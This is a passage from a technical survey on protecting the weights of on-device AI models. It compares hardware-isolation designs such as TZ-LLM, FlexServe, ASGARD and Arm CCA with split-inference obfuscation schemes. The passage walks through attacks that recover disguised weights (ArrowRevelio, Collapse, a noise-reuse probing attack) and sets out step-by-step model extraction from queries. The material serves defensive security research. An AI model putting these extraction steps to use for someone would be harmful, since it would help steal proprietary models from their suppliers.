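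Wang and colleagues considered hiding pages this way but decided against it. In their tests, the extra page tables slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average, and by 9.8% at worst, while the protection was on. The tables also don't stop other devices from reading memory directly.

FlexServe deals with both problems. Its monitor controls a separate set of tables that limit what each device can read, and it turns the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while. Before it does, a part of the monitor in TrustZone's own memory records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the rest of the monitor. That part checks the hash when the protection comes back on, to make sure the kernel hasn't changed anything. Restarting the protection takes about 3 milliseconds, but the hidden pages must be empty while it is off, so the weights have to load again before the model can answer the first question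 after a break.

FlexServe reuses the normal NPU driver. The monitor moves the driver into a sandbox that the kernel cannot access, and restricts the NPU to hidden pages so that it cannot copy weights into ordinary memory. Each switch takes 0.21 milliseconds. The manufacturer's NPU software was closed and didn't allow the changes Wu and colleagues needed, so they used code from a project that had reverse-engineered it.

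FlexServe decoded 0.57% to 6.29% more slowly than an unprotected system. For comparison, Wu and colleagues built an improved TrustZone system that is similar to TZ-LLM but not the same program. It uses the NPU and overlaps its steps, but still needs a contiguous block of memory. With no weights already loaded, FlexServe produced its first token 1.85 times as fast as this system on average. The two were about equally fast when other programs used no memory, and FlexServe's advantage grew as those programs used more.

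### ASGARD gives a virtual machine the NPU

ASGARD (Moon et al.) uses pKVM, Android's hypervisor, to run the model in a protected virtual machine instead of the secure world. The virtual machine runs Linux, so the NPU manufacturer's software works without changes. That software would not run on the specialized operating systems in most secure worlds. ASGARD also avoids changing the firmware at EL3, which manufacturers usually keep closed.

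During verified start-up, before an attacker can run anything, the hypervisor takes control of the page tables, the switch that resets the NPU, and the units that limit devices' access to memory. The virtual machine starts only if the platform is genuine, the manufacturer's lock is in place and the model's supplier has signed the machine's software. It then uses attestation to identify itself to the supplier's server, which sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model with a key that only it can obtain and saves the encrypted copy on the phone, so it doesn't have to download the model again.

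When the machine requests the NPU, the hypervisor gives it the NPU's controls and lets the NPU read the machine's memory. No other device can read that memory. When the machine finishes, the hypervisor resets the NPU so no weights remain in it. The normal system can take back the NPU or the memory at any time, but the hypervisor wipes the memory first.

Most of the remaining delay comes from interrupts, the signals that the NPU sends to the processor. It sends one whenever it reaches an operation that it can't perform. These signals go to the normal kernel first, so the processor has to leave the virtual machine and come back. Moon and colleagues grouped the unsupported operations together. For a small text-generating model, this cut the trips from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.88% to 3.26%. For MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, the total slowdown was 2.01%, including the NPU handover.

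ASGARD's tests provide less evidence about large language models, because each virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory and the text-generating model produced a single step of output from 16 tokens. Wu and colleagues object that a virtual machine wastes memory on its own kernel and software, but Moon and colleagues shrank these to 17.4 MB, which is little next to 8 GB of weights. A bigger problem is that ASGARD reserves all of the virtual machine's memory at startup and, unlike FlexServe, has no way to lend pages back to other apps. Google's AISeal also uses a protected virtual machine, though *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) presents it as protection for users' personal data.

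### How the designs compare

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | TrustZone's secure world | TrustZone's secure world | Protected virtual machine |
| Main trusted code | Secure operating system (about 17,000 lines), NPU driver (about 1,000), inference program, EL3 firmware | Monitor (about 4,500 lines), inference program (8,300), secure operating system | Hypervisor (about 14,000 lines), 17.4 MB of software in the virtual machine, the secure world |
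| How it uses the NPU | Small secure driver works with the normal one | Normal driver runs in a sandbox | Manufacturer's driver runs in the virtual machine |
| Memory for weights | One unbroken region that grows and shrinks | Scattered pages that the normal system can request back | Pages set aside when the machine starts |
| Largest language model tested | 8 billion weights | 8 billion weights | A small text model |
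| Slowdown against unprotected use | First token 5.2–28.3%, decoding 1.3–4.9% | Decoding 0.57–6.29% | 2.01% on MobileNetV1 |
| Attacks out of scope | Physical, side-channel, denial of service | Physical, side-channel, denial of service | Physical, side-channel |

The slowdowns come from different models and comparisons, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The amounts of trusted code aren't directly comparable either. ASGARD's hypervisor is small, but a flaw in the Linux system inside its virtual machine could also expose the weights.

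That flaw matters more to the phone's owner if it is in the secure world. A large inference program there takes prompts from untrusted apps, so a flaw in it could put the secure world's fingerprints and keys at risk, as well as the normal world's memory. Wang and colleagues limit the danger by running the program and its NPU driver without special privileges and keeping both out of other secure programs' memory. ASGARD's virtual machine has no access to the secure world, so a flaw in its inference program puts less at risk.

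All three teams used development boards with chips from one family, Rockchip's RK3588, and none of their results come from a retail phone. Wang and colleagues used an Orange Pi 5 Plus with the RK3588, and Moon and colleagues used the closely related RK3588S. Wu and colleagues name only their board, the NanoPC-T6, which also has an RK3588.

A retail phone would be harder to adapt than a development board. Researchers can replace the hypervisor and secure operating system on a board, but on a phone the manufacturer would normally have to sign the new software. NPUs also differ. Moon and colleagues found that on Google's Pixel 6 the hypervisor would have to send a request to the secure world to reset the NPU, which would add code and delay. Wang and colleagues concluded from Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver that they could extract a small secure driver from it too.

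The percentages might change on a phone. A faster NPU would finish its arithmetic sooner, leaving TZ-LLM less time to decrypt data and allocate memory while the NPU is busy. But some phones have hardware that decrypts data as it comes out of storage. The boards lacked this, but Wu and colleagues simulated it and found that it could cut FlexServe's wait for the first token by another 16%.

### One prompt, three ways

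Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the wait for a 512-token prompt on the eight-billion-weight model. The simple secure design takes about 176 seconds, with 11.6 seconds of preparation and 164 seconds of prefill. With the NPU, prefill should take about 13 seconds (164 ÷ 12.5), which is the whole wait on an unprotected device that already has the model in memory. TZ-LLM adds 13.0% to 18.9% to that for prompts of this length, so the user would wait about 15 or 16 seconds, and nearly all the time saved over the simple design comes from using the NPU.

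Wu and colleagues used another board and a 128-token prompt, so their times are shorter. They give the time for each step with an eight-billion-weight model, in seconds:

| Step | Unprotected, with NPU | Simple secure world, without NPU | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get 8 GB of memory | 0.56 | 6.44 | 0.57 |
| Read the file | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Decrypt the weights | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Process the prompt | 1.94 | 30.06 | 2.83 |
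| Total, one step after another | 5.77 | 41.09 | 7.99 |

The two NPU times come from separate measurements, so protection did not necessarily cause the gap between 1.94 and 2.83 seconds. Both the unprotected system and FlexServe overlap their steps. With perfect overlap, each would take about as long as its slowest step, reading the file, which takes 3.27 seconds. The real times are longer, partly because decryption competes with the model for the processor. Running decryption and the model at once slowed FlexServe's prompt processing from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds. Still, users may barely notice the decryption because they have to wait for the file anyway.

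### Which attackers full isolation stops

Isolation guarantees that someone who takes over the kernel after startup cannot read the weights, provided that the phone started with approved software and the trusted code beneath or beside the kernel has no exploitable flaw. This protects the weights from malware that exploits the kernel after a clean start, from an owner who roots a locked phone the same way, and from an app without root, which has even less access.

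Running the whole model in isolated hardware doesn't fully protect it from an owner who unlocks the bootloader, and the designs differ in how they handle this case. ASGARD's virtual machine won't start on an unlocked phone, so the model should stay encrypted, but the owner can't use it. FlexServe relies on the kernel being sound at start-up, which isn't guaranteed once the owner can replace it. TZ-LLM never trusts the normal system, so its protection should survive a modified version of Android, provided that the manufacturer's checks on the secure world still work after unlocking. None of the three is designed to stop a person who opens the case and probes the hardware.

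Even where the guarantee holds, an attacker can record the model's answers or stop it from running. They can also learn something about the model's structure, because TZ-LLM reveals the sizes of the blocks of weights it loads, and ASGARD's interrupts show when the NPU has reached an unsupported operation.

Moon and colleagues also describe a possible attack on the weights. In ASGARD, a hostile kernel can send a false signal that the NPU has finished, so the next step runs on incomplete data. If the attacker could force that data to be all ones, for example, a layer that multiplies its input by its weights might output the weights. They think it would be very hard to carry that output through a deep network to the final answer. They suggest that the hypervisor could check whether signals are genuine, but their prototype did not include this check.

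### Hardware that hides memory from the hypervisor too

FlexServe and ASGARD both depend on software at the hypervisor's level. Arm has designed an extension, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), that would remove this dependence. It creates virtual machines called realms, whose memory the hardware hides from the kernel, the hypervisor and TrustZone's secure world. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but separate firmware enforces the isolation.

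In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put a language model and the program that uses it into separate realms. They count about 27,000 lines of code in the new firmware, compared with 300,000 in an ordinary hypervisor. That comparison makes CCA look better than it should on Android, because the part of pKVM that enforces isolation is smaller than the new firmware. The stronger argument for CCA is that even a compromised secure world could not read the model.

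The protected system was less than 5.15% slower than ordinary programs on the same board. But it didn't use an accelerator, and a one-billion-weight model took 290 seconds to answer a typical chatbot question in a realm and 278 seconds even without protection. An earlier test, *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), found an overhead of 17% to 22% for running whole models in a realm.

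CCA can also encrypt a realm's memory, which Moon and colleagues expect to help against people who probe the memory chips. *PORTAL* (Sang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) warns that relying on memory encryption to protect data passing between the processor and other devices slows a phone and drains its battery faster.

Abdollahi and colleagues imitated CCA in software on a development board because they could not buy a chip that supports it. The first chips expected to support it are for data centres, and include Microsoft's Cobalt 200 in 2026 and Fujitsu's Monaka in 2027 (Bertschi, 2026).

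## The case for splitting a model between trusted and untrusted hardware

Full isolation must protect the accelerator, which usually means changing software that the phone's manufacturer controls. Split inference instead leaves the accelerator untrusted. A small program in the TEE keeps a secret and releases a disguised copy of the weights into ordinary memory. The GPU or NPU does the heavy arithmetic on the disguised weights, and the TEE uses its secret to correct the results. An attacker who controls the kernel can copy everything the accelerator sees, but the copy should be useless without the secret.

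DynaMO also disguises weights, but a thief can copy everything its models need to run. In a split design, the thief gets only the part outside the TEE, which doesn't work by itself. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from DynaMO's, tested this with six methods of disguising weights. An attacker who used the disguised weights unchanged got about 40% accuracy on average, compared with 91% for an attacker with the real weights.

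### From Slalom to ArrowCloak

A neural network can be split because some of its operations need much less computation than others. Matrix multiplications use nearly all the weights and take most of the time. Steps such as ReLU and normalization are light enough to run in a TEE.

Slalom (2019) introduced the split to protect users' inputs rather than the weights. Its TEE added random numbers to each input before sending it to the GPU, then removed their effect from the results and checked the GPU's computations. According to *Amulet*, this made ResNet-18, a common image classifier, 14 times slower than without protection.

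DarkneTZ (2020) kept the model's deepest layers inside the TEE and left the others outside undisguised, so an attacker could read most of the model. Later designs disguised the weights they placed outside the TEE. Soter (2022) multiplied them by secret numbers. ShadowNet (2023) reordered and scaled the filters of image models. TransLinkGuard (2024) reordered the weights of language models, and TSQP (2025) adapted scaling to quantized models. ArrowCloak (2025) combined scaling and reordering with a mask, a set of numbers added to the weights.

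### Why a perfect disguise costs too much

A layer with inputs *X* and weights *W* has to compute *XW*. The TEE releases a disguised weight matrix, *O*(*W*). The accelerator computes *X*·*O*(*W*) and returns it to the TEE, which recovers *XW*. The recovery has to be exact and require much less work than computing *XW* directly. The disguise also has to stop an attacker from building a surrogate model that performs about as well as the original.

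The obvious disguise is to add a completely random number to every weight. If *R* is the matrix of random numbers, then *O*(*W*) = *W* + *R*, and the accelerator returns

*X*(*W* + *R*) = *XW* + *XR*

The TEE has to subtract *XR*. But *R* is as large as *W* and has no pattern, so computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, and offloading the layer saves the TEE no work. The TEE can't compute *XR* in advance either, because *X* depends on what the user asks.

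Designers therefore use disguises with a simple structure, which the TEE can undo with little computation. The table gives the TEE's work for one token in a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Undoing scaling, for example, takes one division per column.

| Disguise | TEE's work to undo it | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask on every weight | 16.8 million multiplications | No practical scheme |
| Sparse mask, which changes only a few weights | About 168,000 multiplications if it changes 1% | Magnitude (about 1%), NNSplitter (about 0.002%) |
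| Low-rank mask, which adds multiples of a few shared vectors to the columns | 8,192 multiplications per shared vector | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| Scaling each column | 4,096 divisions | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| Reordering the columns | No arithmetic, only copying | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

The same structure that makes a disguise cheap to undo can help an attacker see through it.

### Matching columns by direction

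Suppose *W* has three columns, (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 4). The TEE multiplies them by 2, 0.5 and 3, and releases them in the order third, first, second. The accelerator receives (9, 0, 12), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

For the input (1, 1, 1), the original columns give 1, 2 and 7. The accelerator returns 21, 2 and 1. The TEE divides these by 3, 2 and 0.5 to get 7, 1 and 2, then puts them back in their original order.

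Scaling changed each column's length but not its direction. This matters because many suppliers start from a public base model, which anyone can download, and fine-tune it on private data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the public columns were (1, 0.1, 0), (0, 2, 0.2) and (3, 0.2, 4). An attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

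| Disguised column | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 12) | 0.60 | 0.08 | **1.00** |
| (2, 0, 0) | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | **1.00** | 0.04 |

The attacker can read the original order from the highest number in each row, then estimate the scaling by comparing column lengths. The first disguised column has length 15, and its public match has length 5.004. Shrinking the disguised column to that length gives (3.002, 0, 4.003), almost exactly the original (3, 0, 4).

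*No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, had already exploited the resemblance between public and private models. According to *Amulet*, the attack uses similarities in how their weights are distributed. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, TEESlice, runs a small private part of the model in the TEE and public layers on the GPU. The private weights do not need to be disguised, but the supplier has to retrain the model in its divided form, which affects accuracy. In *Amulet*'s comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, TEESlice raised the accuracy of the image classifier AlexNet from 55.63% to 60.11% but lowered that of ResNet-18 from 74.68% to 71.53%.

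*Game of Arrows* (2025) introduced ArrowMatch, an attack that uses directions much as in the example. It matches the columns to a public model, then uses the protected model's answers to fit their lengths. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack showed five widely adopted defences preserve direction. *Game of Arrows* also proposed ArrowCloak as the remedy.

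### One mask for every column

ArrowCloak turns each column away from its original direction by adding a multiple of one shared vector, *v*. If *w* is an original column, the TEE releases

*pw* + *qv*

where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ from column to column. The scheme makes *v* by adding up multiples of the layer's own columns. In the toy example, adding the three columns once each gives *v* = (4, 2, 4). Keep the scales of 2, 0.5 and 3, and let *q* be 3, 5 and 1. The disguised columns, before reordering, are:

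- (2, 0, 0) + 3*v* = (14, 6, 12)
- (0, 1, 0) + 5*v* = (20, 11, 20)
- (9, 0, 12) + *v* = (13, 2, 16)

All three masked columns now resemble the third public column most closely, with similarities of 0.94, 0.94 and 1.00, so matching by direction no longer works. The TEE can still undo the mask with little computation. For the input (1, 1, 1), the accelerator returns 32, 51 and 31. The TEE multiplies the input by *v* once, which gives 10, and uses that result for every column: (32 − 3 × 10) ÷ 2 = 1, (51 − 5 × 10) ÷ 0.5 = 2, and (31 − 10) ÷ 3 = 7.

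ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch almost to the black-box baseline, which is how well an attacker can do without seeing any weights. But sharing one vector leaves a pattern across the whole matrix, because every column has moved along the same line. Liu and colleagues exploited this with an attack called ArrowRevelio, which they published in August 2026:

1. Find the direction along which the disguised columns vary most. If the mask is strong, this is almost exactly the direction of *v*.
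2. Remove the part of every disguised and public column that lies along this direction. The mask disappears.
3. Compare what is left by cosine similarity, and choose the best one-to-one matching for the whole layer.
4. Estimate *p* and the amount of mask in each column, then subtract the mask and divide by *p*.

In the toy example, removing the direction of *v* restores the correct similarities to at least 0.99, and all the wrong ones are below zero. Three columns are too few to find that direction reliably, but a real layer has hundreds or thousands. In the three classifiers where Liu and colleagues measured the error, their estimate of the direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. The last step uses the supplier's disguised columns rather than the public ones, so the copy keeps the private fine-tuning that the thief wants.

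The attack matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in the six combinations of model and task tested. The copies of three classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The weakest copy, of an image classifier, was 90.78% accurate, compared with 92.37% for the original. A copied emoji generator kept the main subject in all six published examples, but some fine details differed. The attack took 11.5 seconds on the language model BERT and needed neither training data nor any answers from the protected model.

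ArrowCloak also came with a theoretical argument that linked recovering the weights to Learning with Errors, the problem of finding secret numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and base encryption systems on it. To rely on that difficulty, ArrowCloak's designers would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the argument only rewrites ArrowCloak's equation to look like the hard problem. The resemblance is also incomplete, because the standard problem uses independent random numbers, whereas ArrowCloak's matrices all depend on the same weights.

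More shared vectors would make the mask harder to remove. With 64, the BERT copy still agreed with the original 95.53% of the time. Agreement fell to 74.43% with 256 and to 48.05% with 512, which is about chance level for a task with two possible answers. But undoing each shared vector takes 0.20% as much arithmetic as running all the protected multiplications inside the TEE. Undoing 512 therefore takes as much arithmetic as running them there, so the split no longer saves the TEE any.

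### One attack on the whole family

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the cheap disguises have a common weakness. However a designer combines them, and in whatever order, the result has the form

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* is a low-rank mask, *D* scales the columns and Π reorders them. Adding more layers of the same disguises therefore doesn't create a new kind of protection, only larger masks or different scales and orders.

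None of these steps hides the directions of the columns well. Reordering and scaling don't change direction, and a sparse mask barely changes it because most entries stay the same. A low-rank mask affects only a few directions out of hundreds or thousands. If a column has 768 entries and the mask uses two shared vectors, 766 dimensions of the column are exposed once an attacker finds those vectors.

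Some schemes regularly change how they disguise the model's weights, to stop attackers from gathering evidence about any one version. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, exploits these changes by comparing the different disguised versions of the same weights in three stages.

First, the attacker works out which columns correspond across different views. Two groups of disguised columns contain fewer independent directions when they come from the same originals, so the attacker can pair columns up by swapping them in and out and counting the directions. Next, the attacker compares four aligned views to find and subtract the low-rank masks. Finally, the attacker matches the columns to the public base model, estimates their lengths and looks for entries that differ unusually from the public ones, which are probably part of the sparse mask. A short round of fine-tuning, using at most 1% as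 much data as the original training set, corrects the remaining errors.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on five published schemes, including TransLinkGuard, TSQP and ArrowCloak, and on the combined form. They used four models and ten combinations of model and task:

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Public base model and 1% of the data, but no weights | 62.51% |
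| The same, plus the disguised weights, using Collapse | 89.97–90.63%, depending on the scheme |
| The real weights | 91.11% |

The largest model had 1.54 billion weights. The comparison used one random seed, so small differences between schemes mean little, but the gap of more than 27 percentage points over the attacker without weights is much too large to attribute to the choice of seed.

### An attack that needs no public model

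ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio, Collapse and the attack in *No Privacy Left Outside* all depend on the public model that the supplier started from. A supplier who trains a model from scratch and never publishes a related one would be safer from these attacks. When Liu and colleagues gave ArrowRevelio a separately trained model with the same architecture instead of the correct public model, it matched only 0.09% of the columns.

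That wouldn't stop the attack that Saini, Jiang and Liu published in February 2026 in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. The attack exploits the way a TEE might hide the numbers passing between layers. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE has to reorder these numbers to suit the next set of disguised weights. An attacker who saw them before and after could work out the secret order, so the TEE first adds random noise *m*. The accelerator's answer then includes the unwanted product *mW*, which the TEE has to subtract.

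The earlier dilemma recurs when the noise is added to the inputs instead of the weights. The TEE must multiply each new noise vector by *W*. With this method, in Saini and colleagues' tests of the eight-billion-weight LLaMA-3, the user waited 187 seconds for the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt. A shortcut reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. The TEE prepares ten noise vectors and their products with *W* in advance, then mixes the vectors in random proportions to make each new noise vector *m*. Mixing the stored products in the same proportions gives *mW* without another large multiplication.

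The noise looks different every time, but it is always a mixture of the same ten vectors. An attacker who controls the device can find them as follows:

1. Send the TEE a list of zeros. It returns nothing but reordered noise.
2. Repeat this slightly more than ten times. The results reveal every direction the noise can take, so the attacker can build a filter that removes it.
3. Send a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. After filtering, the result shows where the TEE moved the 1.
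4. Do the same for every other position.

For LLaMA-3 8B, the attack took 14,346 requests and about 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers at that rate. A layer of the 405-billion-weight version took about 101 minutes. Using more noise vectors only lengthened the attack in proportion, and choosing a random subset each time didn't stop it either. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. Without the TEE slowing it down, it produced 240 tokens a second instead of 18.

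Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation built from TransLinkGuard's published design, and measured speed on a server with Intel's TEE, not on a phone. They argue that designers have to reuse noise because the secure alternative is too slow. Their result therefore applies to any version of TransLinkGuard that reuses noise, but doesn't show that the reordering itself is easy to break. The attack also requires someone to send the TEE specially chosen inputs. Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assume a more passive attacker, who runs the model normally and records the data the accelerator processes, but an attacker who controls the kernel can do both.

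Soter and TSQP have a related weakness in how they detect tampering. They hide test inputs among the real ones and check whether the accelerator returns correct results for them. To save time, Soter makes each test by mixing ten stored inputs. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn to recognize these mixtures, return correct results for them and change the results for all other inputs. This matters to a supplier who wants to prevent altered results, even if the weights stay secret.

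### Newer disguises

Zhou and colleagues followed their attack with a defence that blends two original columns into each released one, so it no longer points in the direction of either. In the toy example, blending (2, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 0). The defence also blends the rows of the weights, and the TEE adjusts the inputs to compensate. Each blend involves only two columns or rows, so undoing it takes little computation. On their prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

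Against this defence, Collapse's average accuracy dropped to 62.23%, about the same as for an attacker without any weights. But the average hides some leakage. For a small Qwen model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the attacker reached 66.94% with the disguised weights and 51.17% without them. Zhou and colleagues also did not adapt Collapse to the new defence, and ArrowCloak had likewise done well against the attack it was designed to stop. They make no claim of general security and leave attacks designed to undo the blending to later work.

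*Amulet* takes a different approach to the dilemma by making each layer's disguise cancel the previous one. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are random matrices, one layer's output arrives as *YQ*₁ instead of *Y*. The next layer's disguised weights are *Q*₁⁻¹*WQ*₂, where *Q*₁⁻¹ reverses the effect of *Q*₁. The accelerator computes

(*YQ*₁)(*Q*₁⁻¹*WQ*₂) = *YWQ*₂

A layer's result is correct except for a new disguise, which the next layer cancels. The TEE only has to disguise the first input and restore the final output, so its workload stays manageable even with dense random matrices that mix every column with every other.

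ReLU makes this harder because it treats each number separately and gives wrong answers if the numbers are mixed together. Before each ReLU, *Amulet* has the accelerator convert the mixture into a shuffled, larger set of numbers, each an original value multiplied by a positive random number. The accelerator then applies ReLU and converts the results back. These conversions add computation.

On a laptop with Intel's TEE, models protected this way took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones. The image classifier ResNet-50 grew from 90 to 266 MB. *Amulet* uses fresh random masks for every request, which avoids the reuse that Saini and colleagues exploited. The TEE can prepare the masks while the device is idle. Preparing them took 0.72 seconds per request for the smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model.

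The evidence for *Amulet*'s security consists of theorems and plots of the disguised weights, with no attempt to recover a model. The theorems state that each layer's disguised weights and inputs reveal no information about the real weights. The paper then argues that running the layers one after another reveals nothing more. Its own equations cast doubt on that second step. In an attention block, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, two of the weight matrices appear as *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S* and *S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*. An attacker who multiplies them gets

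(*N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S*)(*S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*) = *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ*N*

The secret matrix *S* cancels. A matrix of this form has exactly the same eigenvalues (a set of numbers that characterize a matrix) as *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ. The eigenvalues aren't enough to rebuild the weights, but they give exact information about them and might help an attacker identify the public base model. Theorems about one layer at a time don't rule out leaks like this, which appear only when somebody combines several matrices.

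*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises image models that use convolution. It subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels (small grids of weights) from each real kernel, then adds decoy kernels and shuffles the channels. The accelerator runs all the kernels, and the TEE ignores the decoys' results and adds the mixture's contribution back to the rest. Zheng and colleagues report that the best existing attacks did no better than random guessing when the attacker had up to 10% of the training data.

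That score is surprisingly low, because an attacker with some of the training data can usually beat random guessing without looking at the weights. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, attackers who started from badly disguised weights did worse than those who ignored them. *MirageNet*'s result may therefore show that existing attacks used the disguised weights poorly, rather than that the weights reveal nothing. Its abstract also reports a 16% reduction in overhead, next to a note to replace that figure with the real one.

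A more specific reason for caution is that *MirageNet*'s algorithm, to save time, subtracts the same mixture from every real kernel in a layer. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are two kernels and *M* is the mixture, the attacker sees *W*₁ − *M* and *W*₂ − *M*. Subtracting one from the other cancels *M* and leaves *W*₁ − *W*₂. The attacker would still have to recognize the decoys and undo the shuffling, but the shared mixture is the same kind of pattern that exposed ArrowCloak.

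### What the hardware protects

In a split design, the hardware protects the secret and the steps that run inside the TEE. It can also make the supplier's copy of the model depend on that TEE, so someone who copies only the files can't use them. The secrecy of the released weights depends entirely on the disguise. The attacks on ArrowCloak, TransLinkGuard and the other schemes all succeeded without breaking into a TEE, and Liu et al., Saini et al. and Zhou et al. assumed that the TEE worked perfectly.

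Full isolation fails only if someone finds a flaw in the hardware or trusted software, and the manufacturer can often fix a software flaw before others exploit it. A split design can fail even when neither has a flaw. An attacker can also record the disguised weights today and wait for a better attack. If one appears, an update can protect the next model but not the weights already recorded.

The argument that splitting is faster has also weakened. It was persuasive when the alternative was to run a whole model on the TEE's processor, but full-isolation prototypes that use an NPU slow a language model's decoding by only a few percent. Saini and colleagues' split system ran at less than a tenth of the unprotected speed, and *Amulet*'s models took at least 2.8 times as long as unprotected ones. These tests used different machines and models, so they don't give an exact ranking. In Zhou and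 colleagues' prototype, the GPU accounted for only about 6 of ArrowCloak's 923 milliseconds, and most of the rest went on moving data and recovering results. That prototype was written in Python and a better one would be faster, but most split designs would still have to pass data between the TEE and the accelerator at every layer.

Splitting is still easier to deploy, because it can use an accelerator with no protection of its own. For a supplier who can't get a protected accelerator, it adds a real obstacle on top of software obfuscation. But the supplier should judge it as obfuscation, by how well the disguise withstands attackers who know exactly how it works. ArrowCloak and the other schemes that Collapse broke failed that test, and the published evidence for the newer designs doesn't yet include such a test.

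## The case for assuming that any shipped model will be copied

Because a supplier can't recall weights once they leak, some people argue that it should plan as though somebody will copy every model it ships. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every customer's device holds the same weights.
2. Attackers can buy the weakest phone that the supplier supports and keep trying for as long as they like.
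3. At least one of them will eventually succeed.
4. The copy will keep working wherever the thief runs it.

If all four are true, a thief needs to succeed only once, on any supported phone, while the model is still worth stealing. Enough independent attempts would make the third premise almost certain. If 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting a model, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But real attempts aren't independent, because everyone attacking the same phone faces the same defences. They may all fail against a sound design or all succeed through a single flaw.

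### Separate keys, revoked keys and new models

A supplier can encrypt the model with a different key for each phone, so that a stolen key opens only one phone's file. But every file decrypts to the same weights, so the first premise still holds. Giving each customer slightly different weights would help more, because the supplier could trace a leaked copy to a customer. The leaked copy would still work, though, and two customers could find the differences by comparing their copies.

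Revoking keys weakens the second premise. If a supplier discovers that attackers have broken a certain phone, its server can stop sending that phone keys. This protects only models shipped after that discovery.

Replacing the model every few months weakens the fourth premise, because a stolen copy goes out of date. This helps more with a fraud detector, which may miss the latest frauds after six months, than with a card scanner, which will still read cards. The attacker's method may also work on the new version with little change. There is little published evidence on how well any of these measures works in practice.

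The third premise has been tested more, with mixed results. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, a 2024 survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues, reports trying Sun and colleagues' memory-searching tool on ten encrypted models from real apps without obtaining a single complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, some never ran their models, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. These obstacles hinder bulk copying, but a thief who wants one bank's model can open an account there.

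*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved the same method by tracing an app's calls while it used its model, which filled in missing information about the model's inputs and outputs. It extracted 19 of 21 encrypted models, compared with 7 for the older tool. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a determined attacker will succeed against software-only protection. For a model in isolated hardware, that assumption depends on whether somebody finds a flaw in the hardware or its trusted software.

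### Copying a model from its answers

Even if nobody ever sees the weights, an attacker can use a model's answers to build a surrogate. For a very simple model, this is just algebra. Suppose a model computes

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

and displays *y*. The input (0, 0) returns *b*, (1, 0) returns *w*₁ + *b*, and (0, 1) returns *w*₂ + *b*, so three questions reveal the whole model. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that attackers could closely copy linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries.

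A large network has too many weights for this, so the attacker trains a surrogate instead:

1. Collect inputs of the right kind, such as photos from a public dataset.
2. Run them through the app and record the answers.
3. Download a public model with a similar architecture.
4. Train it until its answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

If *f*(*x*) is the protected model's answer to input *x*, and *S*(*x*) is the surrogate's, training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the total error

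Σ *loss*(*S*(*xᵢ*), *f*(*xᵢ*))

over all the inputs *xᵢ* that the attacker tried. The number of inputs is the query budget. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the attacker's problem as choosing the queries that reveal the most within that budget.

The black-box baseline is the quality of the best surrogate an attacker can build this way, without access to the weights. Hiding the weights can at best limit an attacker to this baseline, so researchers use it to judge split inference. *TensorShield* (2025), for example, compares its protection with a model that runs entirely inside the TEE.

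Researchers measure a surrogate's accuracy, meaning how often it is right, and how often it agrees with the original. If two models each get 90 out of 100 photos right but make their mistakes on different photos, they agree on only 80. Accuracy matters most to a thief who wants a product to sell, while agreement matters more to one who wants to find inputs that fool the original. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends reporting agreement at each number of queries, because a final score alone doesn't show whether the attack took ten queries or millions.

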